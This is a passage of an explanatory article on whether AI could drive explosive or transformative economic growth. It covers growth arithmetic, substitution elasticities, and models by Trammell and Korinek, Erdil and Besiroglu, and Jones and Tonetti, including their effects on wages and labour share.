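# Would AI-driven growth remake the economy within a decade or two?

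## What "fundamentally different" could mean, and the growth arithmetic behind it

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. In the countries that lead in technology, output per person has grown roughly 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution, and electricity, cars and computers did not permanently change that pace. If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do much of the work that people do now, including some of the research behind new technology, output might grow far faster than it ever has. It might also grow only slightly faster, as it did with most earlier inventions.

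Three positions cover most of the debate. The first is that growth in rich countries stays near 2 percent a year, perhaps with a few tenths of a point added. The second is that it climbs to 4 or 5 percent. The third is that it reaches 10 to 30 percent, which no country at the technological frontier has ever sustained. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points.

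The disagreement over AI-driven growth is partly about what will happen and partly about what people mean by the same words. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The signatories included Daron Acemoglu, whose own estimates of AI's contribution to growth are among the lowest in print. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median academic economist expected large advances in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5 percent a year, against the usual medium-run baseline of 2.0 percent. These views are compatible because a "transformation" need not mean a higher growth rate.

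### Output, inputs and who gets paid

Real gross domestic product (real GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Economists explain it with a production function, which gives total output for any combination of inputs. The simplest version has two inputs, labour (the work people do) and capital (machines, buildings, computers and other equipment). An economy can invest part of its output to make more capital, but it cannot make more workers this way. Much of the argument about AI starts from this difference, because an AI system that does a worker's job is capital.

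Output can also grow when neither input does. A car factory that rearranges its assembly line and gets more cars from the same people and machines has raised its total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. TFP is the standard proxy for technological progress, but it also includes measurement errors.

Everything an economy produces is also somebody's income. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a guide for non-economists, puts the capital share in developed countries at about one third, which leaves about two thirds for workers.

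How AI would change these shares depends on how easily machines can substitute for people, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. A bicycle workshop with 100 frames and 200 wheels can make 100 bicycles, and extra wheels would not let it make more. The elasticity between frames and wheels is zero. If the workshop can weld its frames from either steel or aluminium, a shortage of steel hardly matters, and the elasticity between the two metals is high.

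When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1, the scarce input limits output, and its owner collects a growing share of the income as the other becomes plentiful. For example, a frame maker in a town with far more wheels than frames can charge nearly the full price of a bicycle. When the elasticity is above 1, an economy can keep growing just by adding more of the plentiful input. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later review by Trammell and Korinek (2023), takes the elasticity between labour and capital today to be no greater than 1. Labour is still the scarce input, like the frames. Whether AI will push the elasticity above 1, and for how many kinds of work, is an open question.

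### What different growth rates add up to

Growth compounds, so modest differences in the annual rate lead to large differences in the size of an economy within a decade or two. The table shows an economy's size relative to its starting point, using 4.7 percent annual growth to represent the middle position.

| Growth per year | After 10 years | After 20 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
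| 2 percent | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 35 years |
| 4.7 percent | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 15 years |
| 10 percent | 2.6 times | 6.7 times | 7 years |
| 15 percent | 4.0 times | 16 times | 5 years |
| 30 percent | 14 times | 190 times | under 3 years |

Even at the low end of the debate, AI would add trillions of dollars to the US economy within a decade, but the economy would be recognisably the same. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) supposes that AI adds 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in a US economy of about $32 trillion. The economy would then be $416 billion larger after one year than it would have been without AI, and about 13 percent larger after ten. The post puts the ten-year gain at $4.16 trillion, which is somewhat too low because it applies the 13 percent to today's GDP. If the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year anyway, the gap after ten years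 is more than $5 trillion at today's prices.

Some forecasters report total growth, and others report only the growth that AI adds. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the added growth, which he calls "excess growth". His first two entries, both from 2023, are 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points a year. If growth is normally 2 percent, these imply total growth of 3.5 and 4.8 percent. The 4.8 percent forecast belongs with the middle position.

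A technology can also raise growth temporarily, through a one-time rise in the level of output. If AI makes every workplace 20 percent more productive and firms take ten years to adopt it, growth runs at 3.9 percent instead of 2 during those years. Once every firm has adopted it, growth returns to 2 percent, and the economy stays 20 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. In a second economy, growth rises to 4 percent and stays there. After ten years the two economies are almost the same size, at 1.46 and 1.48 times where they began. After thirty years the first has grown to 2.2 times its original size and the second to 3.2 times.

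So a decade of strong growth figures would not be enough to tell the two apart. They differ in whether the source of the gains renews itself. Electric lighting gave a one-time gain, because a building that already has lights gets little from a second set. A technology that keeps improving, or that speeds up the discovery of other technologies, can keep adding to growth for much longer.

### Three tests for a different economy

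In 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, held a conference on the economics of transformative AI. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that Erik Brynjolfsson told the participants that if the technologists came anywhere close to their aims, "there's no way the economy is going to be the same". He may be right, but the economy could change in at least three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

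A fundamentally different economy could be a much larger one. Applying this test of size takes only a chosen threshold and the growth table. An economy can pass it and remain familiar in most other respects. In the United States, according to Brookings' *Machines of Mind*, output per hour of work grew at over 3 percent a year from the Second World War until the early 1970s, more than doubling in that time. Americans became far richer, but workers' share of income stayed about the same, and the rapid growth did not last.

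A fundamentally different economy could be one that is organised differently. Who earns the income, what the economy produces and what work people do can all change without showing up in GDP growth. For example, if output grows at an ordinary 2 percent a year for twenty years while the labour share falls from two thirds to one third, an income of 100 becomes 149. Workers' income falls from 67 to 50, while capital owners' income rises from 33 to 99. Total wages have fallen by a quarter and capital income has tripled.

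Work has already changed this much once, although it took much longer. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) think it likely that machines have taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks people performed in 1800. People moved to other tasks, many of which nobody in 1800 could have described. The paper offers this as a warning against defining AI's importance by the percentage of tasks it automates, since the list of human tasks keeps changing. This history also shows that work can change almost completely while the economy grows about 2 percent a year.

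Finally, growth could undergo a change of regime, meaning a lasting change in its rate or in how that rate behaves over time. The economist Nicholas Kaldor described the pattern that would change in 1957. In industrial economies, output per person grows at a roughly constant percentage rate over the long run, and the labour share stays roughly constant too. Economists call these regularities the Kaldor facts and have built most of growth theory to reproduce them. Trammell and Korinek point out that this constancy is fairly recent in historical terms. World growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to insist that it cannot do so again.

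An economy can enter a new growth regime before the change has much effect on its size. Suppose annual growth starts at 2 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year. After ten years the economy is less than 5 percent larger than it would have been at a steady 2 percent, which is too little to make it fundamentally different on grounds of size. But the first Kaldor fact no longer holds, and if the trend continued, growth would reach 12 percent after a century.

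Trammell and Korinek construct a case in which growth takes off while workers keep their share of income. Machines build more machines without human help, so their number multiplies quickly. Making consumer goods still takes both machines and people, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Consumption then grows at a rapid rate set by the multiplying machines, and workers in the consumer sector keep receiving a fixed fraction of its income. But if the elasticity is slightly above 1, the labour share falls as machines accumulate, and if it is slightly below, the shortage of human labour holds consumption back. They call the case a technical possibility and set it aside.

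That case is useful mainly because it is so fragile. The three tests are defined separately, but in most models where machines can replace people throughout production, an economy that passes one soon passes the others. Growth speeds up, output becomes very large, and the labour share falls towards zero.

Wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls. If output grew 30 percent a year for ten years, it would end up 14 times larger. Even if the labour share dropped from two thirds to one tenth, total wages would about double. Workers would be richer but would receive a much smaller share of output, and they might not consider that a success.

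### "Explosive" growth and "transformative" AI

The literature has labels for the more dramatic outcomes, and authors do not use them consistently.

Explosive growth usually means growth in world output of 30 percent a year or more. Tom Davidson used this threshold in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) made it more precise by requiring output in a given year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes an economy that is only recovering from a collapse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe 30 percent as roughly ten times the average growth rate of the industrial age. At that rate, the economy grows about as much in one year as it would in nine years at 3 percent.

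The definition doesn't include a minimum duration for the growth. Erdil and Besiroglu examine three routes to explosive growth, one of which is a burst of automation in a short period. Such a burst could raise output enormously and then fade, so it would meet their definition even though it was a one-time rise in the level of output.

Other authors use "explosion" to describe the shape of the growth path, without setting a numerical threshold. In their 2020 guide, Trammell and Korinek call it a growth explosion when the growth rate itself keeps rising without limit. In the milder type, output is finite at every date. In the other, the equations give infinite output at a finite date, called a singularity. The guide notes that physics rules out the second type, as well as exponential growth that never ends. A singularity therefore indicates that the model stops applying at some earlier point,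 when land, energy or some other limit begins to bind. The economy could still follow such a path for some time before then. Davidson's threshold and the guide's definition classify some paths differently. Steady growth of 30 percent is explosive by Davidson's threshold but not by the guide's definition. A slow climb from 2.0 to 2.1 to 2.2 percent, if it never stops, is a growth explosion in the guide's sense, but it would take 280 years to reach Davidson's threshold.

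"Transformative AI" is looser still. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition, quoted in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), covers AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The same paper sets its own threshold at machines that perform every economically valuable task better than people. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) requires only practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life, and gives electricity and the internal combustion engine as precedents. A technology can meet that standard while growth stays at 2 percent.

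As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines AI as transformative if it increases TFP growth by at least 3 to 5 times the historical average. If normal TFP growth is about 1 percent a year and the definition means a multiple of that rate, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent. Output would grow faster than that, because higher productivity also leads to more investment in machines. In a textbook economy where capital earns a third of income, output per worker eventually grows one and a half times as fast as TFP, so the threshold translates into roughly 4.5 to 7.5 percent a year. An economist who expects 5 percent growth can therefore forecast transformative AI while rejecting explosive growth.

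## The case that AI will remake the economy

The case for growth of 10 to 30 percent a year rests on a machine that does not exist yet, one that can do any job a person can do for less than the person's wage. Proponents add this machine to ordinary growth models and work out what follows. Davidson (2021) used such models in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* to judge whether explosive growth could begin before 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu, of the research institute Epoch AI, weighed three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. Trammell and Korinek, in a 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics*, traced the effects on pay as well as growth.

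They agree that standard theory predicts much faster growth if machines can do nearly all work cheaply. None of them treats explosive growth as certain, and Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities.

### Workers that investment can buy

Investment can buy machines but not people, so each additional machine adds less than the one before. Davidson imagines someone making more and more laptops and handing them out around the world. The first ones make people more productive at work, but eventually nobody is left to use the next one. Because of these diminishing returns, investment alone cannot keep an economy growing today, and long-run growth comes from better technology.

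Now suppose that machines can do every job, from accounting to welding to nursing. A firm with money to invest can buy both a laptop and a machine worker to use it. Together they produce more output, part of which pays for more workers and laptops. Labour has become a reproducible input, meaning one that an economy can increase by investing in it. This holds fully only if machines can do every kind of work. If they could do everything except nursing, investment would increase the supply of other work but not of nursing.

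The simplest model of such an economy is Y = AK, where Y is yearly output, K is the stock of machines, including the machine workers and their tools and buildings, and A is the output one unit of machines yields in a year. Since machines are part of output, Trammell and Korinek describe A as "how many machines a machine can build per year". If the economy invests a share s of its output and a fraction d of its machines wears out each year, the growth rate is sA − d.

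An economy with 100 units of machines and A = 1/3 produces 33 units of output in a year. If it invests a quarter of that output, it adds 8.3 units of machines, and if 5 percent of the original machines wear out, it loses 5. The stock of machines grows by 3.3 percent, and so does output. With A = 1 and 35 percent of output invested, the same economy adds 35 units, loses 5 and grows by 30 percent.

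| Growth per year, with 5 percent depreciation | 25 percent of output invested | 35 percent of output invested |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1/3 | 3.3 percent | 6.7 percent |
| A = 1 | 20 percent | 30 percent |

Machines do all the work in every cell of this table, yet one cell shows ordinary growth for a healthy economy and another meets the definition of explosive growth. Full automation therefore does not determine the growth rate, which depends on how much of its output the economy invests and how much a machine worker costs. Cheaper machine workers mean more output from each dollar of machines. At A = 1/3, even an economy that invested all its output would grow by only 28 percent.

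Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. At the hardware prices they used, the chips and electricity for that much computing cost about $15,000 per machine worker. In their model, growth reaches 30 percent a year if a machine worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output the economy invests. At $15,000 per worker, the economy has to invest 20 percent of its output. Western countries have saved about that share in the past, and several East Asian countries have saved far more.

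The result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. If matching a person takes ten times as much computing, the worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest its entire output. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at that price. They add that the cost of computing has been halving roughly every two and a half years, and at that rate the same worker would be sixteen times cheaper after a decade. They also treat depreciation as negligible. If machines lost 30 percent of their value every year, the required investment would double to 40 percent of output.

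Their estimate leaves out robot bodies, although they note that an industrial robot for a job like spot welding costs about $100,000. It also assumes that an economy where workers are cheap but buildings and equipment are expensive can use many workers with little of either. The modeled economy puts 70 percent of its investment into machine workers, leaving each with about $6,400 of other capital. The US figures used in the model imply about $390,000 per worker today.

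If a machine worker instead needs the same buildings and tools as the person it replaces, the same figures give an A of about 0.27, and an economy that invests 20 percent of its output grows by 5.5 percent a year before depreciation. Even if the machine workers were free, growth would rise only to 5.7 percent. So cheap machine intelligence produces explosive growth in this model only if it needs very little physical capital or also makes physical capital much cheaper.

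The investment share could change too. Income would shift from workers to the owners of machines, who tend to save more of what they earn. High returns on machines would encourage saving, but they would also make people richer and so more willing to spend now. Trammell and Korinek conclude that saving could rise or fall, though under standard assumptions it would not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if A kept rising.

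### Ideas that every machine can use

If A never changes, the AK economy grows at a steady rate. Growth accelerates if A rises as the economy gets larger, and ideas are the main reason to expect this. Once somebody has designed a better solar panel, every factory can use the design at once, whereas only one factory at a time can use a particular machine or worker.

Davidson imagines a second copy of every factory and the workers inside it. Output doubles without any new ideas, because the copies can use the existing ones. But a doubled workforce also contains twice as many researchers. If the extra researchers discover anything useful, both sets of factories become more productive, and output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

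Davidson thinks this feedback explains much of the acceleration in growth before about 1880, when more output led to more people, who had more ideas. The feedback ended when families in rich countries began having fewer children as they became richer. Machine workers would restore it, since more output would buy more workers.

Ideas also get harder to find, and the argument accounts for this. An estimate for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. Doubling all inputs would then multiply output by about 2.5, or 2 times 1.25. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that new ideas would just offset a shortage of land or some other fixed input if doubling workers and machines still raised output by 60 percent, since 1.6 times 1.25 is 2. Growth would accelerate if the shortage were milder.

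Acceleration can still take a long time. The earlier economy with A = 1/3, which invests a quarter of its output, starts with growth of 3.3 percent. If every doubling of its machines immediately raises A by 25 percent, the first doubling takes about 21 years, the second takes about 13, and growth doesn't pass 30 percent for about sixty years. If the economy instead starts with A = 1, growth passes 30 percent in about six years. For a change within a decade or two, the initial cost of machines therefore matters more than the feedback from ideas.

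Trammell and Korinek consider automating production a surer way to speed up growth than automating research. In their review, automating all production work raises growth dramatically even if technology keeps improving at its usual pace. Automating only research might or might not do the same, depending on how well research can be divided among many workers and how quickly discoveries become harder to make.

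### A surge while the tasks are changing hands

Output could also grow explosively for a limited time without full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which production requires many tasks, all of them essential. Machines take over 90 percent of the tasks and do them almost without limit, while people keep the other 10 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold.

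A hundredfold rise is possible even when people still do a tenth of the tasks. Suppose a product takes ten equally long steps, done one after another by separate teams. If machines do nine of the steps almost instantly, the product takes about a tenth of the time. If the nine displaced teams then join the tenth and make the last step ten times faster, the product takes about a hundredth of the original time.

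The growth rate depends on how long the change takes. A hundredfold increase requires growth of 58 percent a year if it takes ten years, 31 percent if it takes seventeen, and less than 10 percent if it takes fifty. Afterwards growth could return to its old rate.

Less favourable assumptions shrink the surge considerably. If people still do a quarter of the tasks and the elasticity between tasks is one third, output rises eightfold, and growth averages 30 percent a year only if the whole rise takes less than eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider these assumptions pessimistic, because studies of the US economy put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. But the elasticity in the model describes how easily one task can replace another, which those studies did not measure.

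The model also assumes practically unlimited machine labour for the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. But Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips alone could support about 10 million virtual researchers in early 2026, if software were as efficient as the brain, and that this capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Five more years at that pace would bring it to 640 million. Erdil and Besiroglu still consider the argument from this surge the weakest of their three, partly because it doesn't guarantee that the change would be quick.

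### Who would earn the income

The AK model has no human workers. Trammell and Korinek add them with Y = AK + BL, where L is the number of people working and B is what each produces. Machines and people are perfect substitutes in this version, so either can do any job.

Suppose that people start with two thirds of all income, that the output of machines grows by 30 percent a year, and that each person keeps producing the same amount. In the first year the economy grows by 10 percent, because machines account for only a third of it. After ten years the machines produce 14 times as much, and people's share of income has fallen from 67 to 13 percent, even though nobody's wage has fallen.

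In nearly all the cases of automated production that Trammell and Korinek consider, workers' share of income keeps falling towards zero, and the income goes instead to whoever owns the machines, or to landowners where land is scarce. They also doubt that governments could permanently steer technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, because that would probably be very inefficient.

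They are much less sure about wages, which depend on how closely machines resemble people. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have exactly the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their earlier level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ even slightly, existing workers' total pay rises, because each group can specialise in what it does relatively well, though some occupations lose. Total pay can rise rapidly if the number of machines does.

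Wages can also fall, because people and machines compete for equipment. A farmer, for example, can spend money on tractors for human drivers or on robots that need no driver. As the robots improve, the farmer buys more of them and fewer tractors, and the remaining drivers produce less because they have less to work with. In Trammell and Korinek's version, with a capital share of one third, wages rise only if technology for human workers improves more than half as fast as the robots. If robots became 20 percent more productive each year, the technology that people use would have to improve by more than 10 percent a year. Wages fall towards zero if machines are perfect substitutes for people, only the machines improve, and both need scarce land.

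Wages might rise for years before falling. As long as some tasks still need people, automation moves workers into those tasks, where more machinery complements their work and makes it more valuable. In a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Trammell and Korinek discuss, wages rise during the transition and then fall as machines take over the last tasks. Rising wages in the 2030s would therefore not rule out a collapse in the 2040s.

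People would probably still pay for some human work. They still spend money on horses and sailboats, long after motor vehicles and motorboats replaced them for most uses. Childcare, sport and religious services may remain human work because customers want a person to provide them. Trammell and Korinek think economic theory cannot determine what such work would pay.

### Nine objections and their ratings

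Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why AI might fail to produce explosive growth even if it could automate most work. They rate the chance that each would be enough to block explosive growth. "Unlikely" means 10 to 33 percent on their scale, and "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 percent.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains would be enormous, and cheaper training would make limits hard to enforce worldwide | Unlikely |
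| Land, energy or slow-to-build capital runs short | Energy use and built-up land could both expand about a hundredfold or more | Unlikely |
| Automation takes many decades | Thirty to forty years looks like the slowest plausible pace, and the last tasks bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI systems are too unreliable to work without supervision | People would have to keep a large share of tasks that other work could not easily replace | Unlikely |
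| Research turns out harder than expected | Growing numbers of machine workers could be enough without faster research | Very unlikely |
| The growth does not show up in GDP | Past revisions to GDP show little systematic error | Unlikely |
| Customers insist on human workers | Output could rise eightfold even if people kept a quarter of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them turned labour into something investment could multiply | Very unlikely |
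| The laws of physics set a ceiling | Current production is far below any known limit | Very unlikely |

The argument that AI differs from earlier technologies is central to this case. Electricity and computers each took over particular tasks but left people essential to production, so the supply of people continued to limit growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu adds that past automation needed engineers to design each machine and firms to reorganise around it. He expects that developers could automate many tasks at once by training AI systems with more computing power.

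His opponent, the economist Matt Clancy, answers that machines have been taking over work for a century, while research budgets and the rewards for replacing expensive labour have grown, yet growth did not speed up. Clancy thinks many small obstacles, from missing data to planning permission, would keep slowing AI down in the same way.

Each of the nine objections in the table looks unlikely to hold on its own, but if they were independent and each had a probability in the middle of its range, the chance that none of them held would be only about one in four. Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate is higher. Given near-complete automation, they consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", or 33 to 66 percent.

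They justify the difference by arguing that the objections tend to be right or wrong together. Several matter only if tasks are very hard to substitute for one another, and most would matter less if large numbers of capable machines were good at finding ways around obstacles. The argument is reasonable, but they do not estimate how strongly the objections are connected, and the verdict depends on that.

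Others who accept the same starting point give different estimates. Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at more than one third if machines can do every job more cheaply than people. Clancy and Besiroglu set the threshold at roughly 20 percent annual growth sustained for ten years. Besiroglu puts the chance of reaching it at 65 percent, and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent. Clancy agrees that the models point towards faster growth, but doubts that they can produce reliable figures for an economy so different from any they have been used to describe.

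### The premise that carries the most weight

All of these probabilities rest on the assumption that machines can do nearly all work at a low cost. That assumption matters more than any other part of the case, and the growth models do not provide evidence for it. Davidson gives such machines a chance of more than 30 percent this century. He gives a similar chance, more than one third, that they would then cause explosive growth. Multiplying the two, he gets a chance of more than 10 percent for explosive growth by 2100.

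Trammell and Korinek argue that full automation will probably happen eventually. People have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, so a machine that matched all of them could also do any new job people invented. Even if its cost never fell, rising wages would one day make it worth buying. But this could take a very long time. If wages grow by 2 percent a year, a machine that costs four times as much as a worker becomes competitive after about seventy years. For full automation within a decade or two, machines, including those that do physical work, would have to become both more capable and much cheaper.

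Proponents mostly give dates later than the next decade or two. In 2021 Davidson saw no sign of explosive growth in economic data and took that as a reason to doubt that it would begin within about twenty years. In 2023 Besiroglu expected most automation to happen around mid-century. AI has improved a great deal since then, which is a reason to expect capable software sooner. That progress is weaker evidence about the cost of robots, buildings and power supplies, and on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures those costs could limit growth in a fully automated economy to about 5 percent.

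## The case that growth will speed up slowly, held back by work machines cannot do

Machines that could do every job would remove the main limit on growth. Some economists instead model an economy where machines can do most jobs but not all. In these models, as long as every product needs some human work, the number of people still limits how much the economy can produce, so growth speeds up only gradually as machines take over the remaining work.

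Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out this argument for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They described production as a long list of tasks, with machines taking over more of them over time. If AI did every task in both production and research, growth could explode. But according to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they concluded that hard-to-improve parts of the economy limit growth, even if AI replaces people in generating ideas.

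Their model took the pace of automation as given and held the productivity of machines and people at each task constant. The most detailed version of the argument is now *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026). They let machines improve, make automation depend on cost, and fit the model to US data since 1950. In their newest full draft, dated 29 March 2026, they warn that the numbers may still change.

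### Output limited by the scarcest task

Suppose a house inspector spends half an hour driving to each house and half an hour inspecting it, completing one inspection an hour. If driving took no time, the inspector could complete two an hour, and further improvements in cars would not raise that number. Inspecting would then be the weak link, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits the total. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates weak links with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

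Jones and Tonetti apply the same idea to a whole economy. Total output Y depends on the output of every task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = Z × (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, each α reflects a task's importance, and Z stands for everything else that makes the economy productive. The argument depends on σ being below 1, which makes the exponent (σ−1)/σ negative. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, and the time needed for a finished product is the total time for its tasks, as in the example of the inspector's hour. When machines can do unlimited amounts of one task, its term falls to zero, but the other terms keep total output finite.

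Within a single task, machines and people are perfect substitutes. K machines and L people together produce mK + hL, where m is the output of each machine and h is the output of each person. Firms use whichever is cheaper, so a task is automated when machines become the cheaper way to do it.

Scarcity also affects pay. Jones notes that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, and they earn more, even though the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that year that hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of their job can raise their pay. Jones expects wages to fall in jobs where AI automates every task, such as driving for Uber.

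### What unlimited software would be worth

The formula gives a simple way to calculate the most that automating part of the economy could add. In a competitive economy, each task's term, as a fraction of the whole sum, equals that task's share of GDP. Making tasks with a combined share s infinitely productive therefore removes a fraction s of the sum and leaves 1 − s. Since output is the sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1), output is multiplied by

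(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else (σ) is 0.5, free and unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, or about 1.02, a one-time gain of about 2 percent.

Jones and Tonetti then consider a much larger change. They assume that cognitive work, which a person could do remotely with a computer, earns half of the roughly two thirds of GDP that goes to workers, so s is one third.

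| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work, displaced workers idle | Unlimited cognitive work, displaced workers take the remaining jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 1.48 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 4.7 times |

At σ = 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti use in most of the paper, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises GDP by only 19 percent. But their calculation leaves the rest of the economy unchanged, so the displaced accountants and programmers produce nothing. The last column extends the calculation by moving all of them into the jobs that still need people. If they worked as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would rise to 48 percent.

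Many of them would need years of retraining, so the true gain probably lies in between. Spread over ten years, a gain of 19 percent would add a little under 2 percentage points to annual growth, and a gain of 48 percent would add about 4. Either would be a one-time rise in the level of output, but it would roughly double or triple US growth for a decade.

### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti base their view of the future on an account of the past. In their model, automating a task adds nothing to TFP at first, and the benefit builds up later. For example, when a machine costs exactly as much as a toll collector, a toll road saves nothing by switching to the machine. The gains come later because the machine keeps improving, while a person collects tolls about as fast as in 1950.

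TFP growth is therefore the sum of a general improvement and an extra boost from machines. The boost equals the capital share multiplied by how much faster machines improve than people. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are

1.2 percent = −0.1 percent + 0.35 × 3.6 percent

Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and nearly everything else netted out to zero. The official TFP figures already exclude the effect of education, so the large rise in workers' schooling over the period doesn't count here. Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing a college graduate today with one from 1950, both writing an essay without a computer. Today's graduate probably wouldn't do much better.

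They also calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth. Most of the growth came from using improving machines for more tasks. Improving machines only for the tasks they already did would soon have added little, because the remaining tasks, the weak links, would have held back output.

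Official data do not record how many tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for a sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different decades. By these estimates, the average automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

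The historical conclusion depends heavily on these answers. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. The lower limit on the gap falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and general improvement could explain 1.1 of the 1.2 percent growth in TFP. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

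### A slow future and a fast one

For their simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

In the slow simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 2 percent in 2020 and reaches only about 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with steady growth.

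The simulation has three variants: machines eventually do every task, they never do the last 3 percent, or they approach full automation without reaching it. The three economies end up completely different, but their paths are almost identical for the first 75 years. So if automation continues at its past pace, whether some work always stays human will hardly affect the economy over the next few decades.

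The fast simulation is based on the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. It assumes that machines in every industry, from farming to nursing, start to improve that quickly. Jones presented newer results in a talk on 1 May 2026 under the name "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-running trend of fitting more and more transistors on a chip.

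| Machines everywhere improve as in computing | March 2026 draft | May 2026 talk |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 4.2 percent | 4.7 percent |
| Growth after 10 years | 6.1 percent | 7.3 percent |
| Growth after 20 years | 9.6 percent | 13.0 percent |
| Income per person after 20 years, relative to steady 2 percent growth | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

Although this model is the best-known argument for slow acceleration, its fast version still produces a very different economy by 2040. Income per person would be roughly four or five times its starting level, compared with one and a half times under steady 2 percent growth. Growth would be near or above 10 percent a year and still rising. In the variant where human work shrinks but never disappears, workers would still keep more than 60 percent of national income, whereas full automation would cause their share to collapse.

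Both simulations start in 2020, but the US economy has not grown at 4 percent a year since then. The fast results better describe what would happen ten and twenty years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers. If that began in 2026, growth would reach 10 to 13 percent around 2046. Jones and Tonetti consider their two simulations extremes and expect something in between, but they do not say how likely either is.

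Whether growth eventually settles down depends on how strongly output, ideas and automation reinforce one another. Jones and Tonetti express this as a single number. Growth levels off if the number is below 1 and keeps accelerating if it is above 1. The number is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one, where growth would level off only in the very distant future, at 19 percent a year. If the automation rate were 2 percent instead of 1.7, their approximate formula would give about 1.1, and growth would eventually accelerate without limit even in the slow simulation.

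Revisions to the slow simulation have changed its results for a century or more from now far more than its results for the next few decades. In the January draft the simulation was already above 1, yet income in 2060 was only 19 percent above trend, compared with 13 percent in March.

### How easily firms can work around a scarce task

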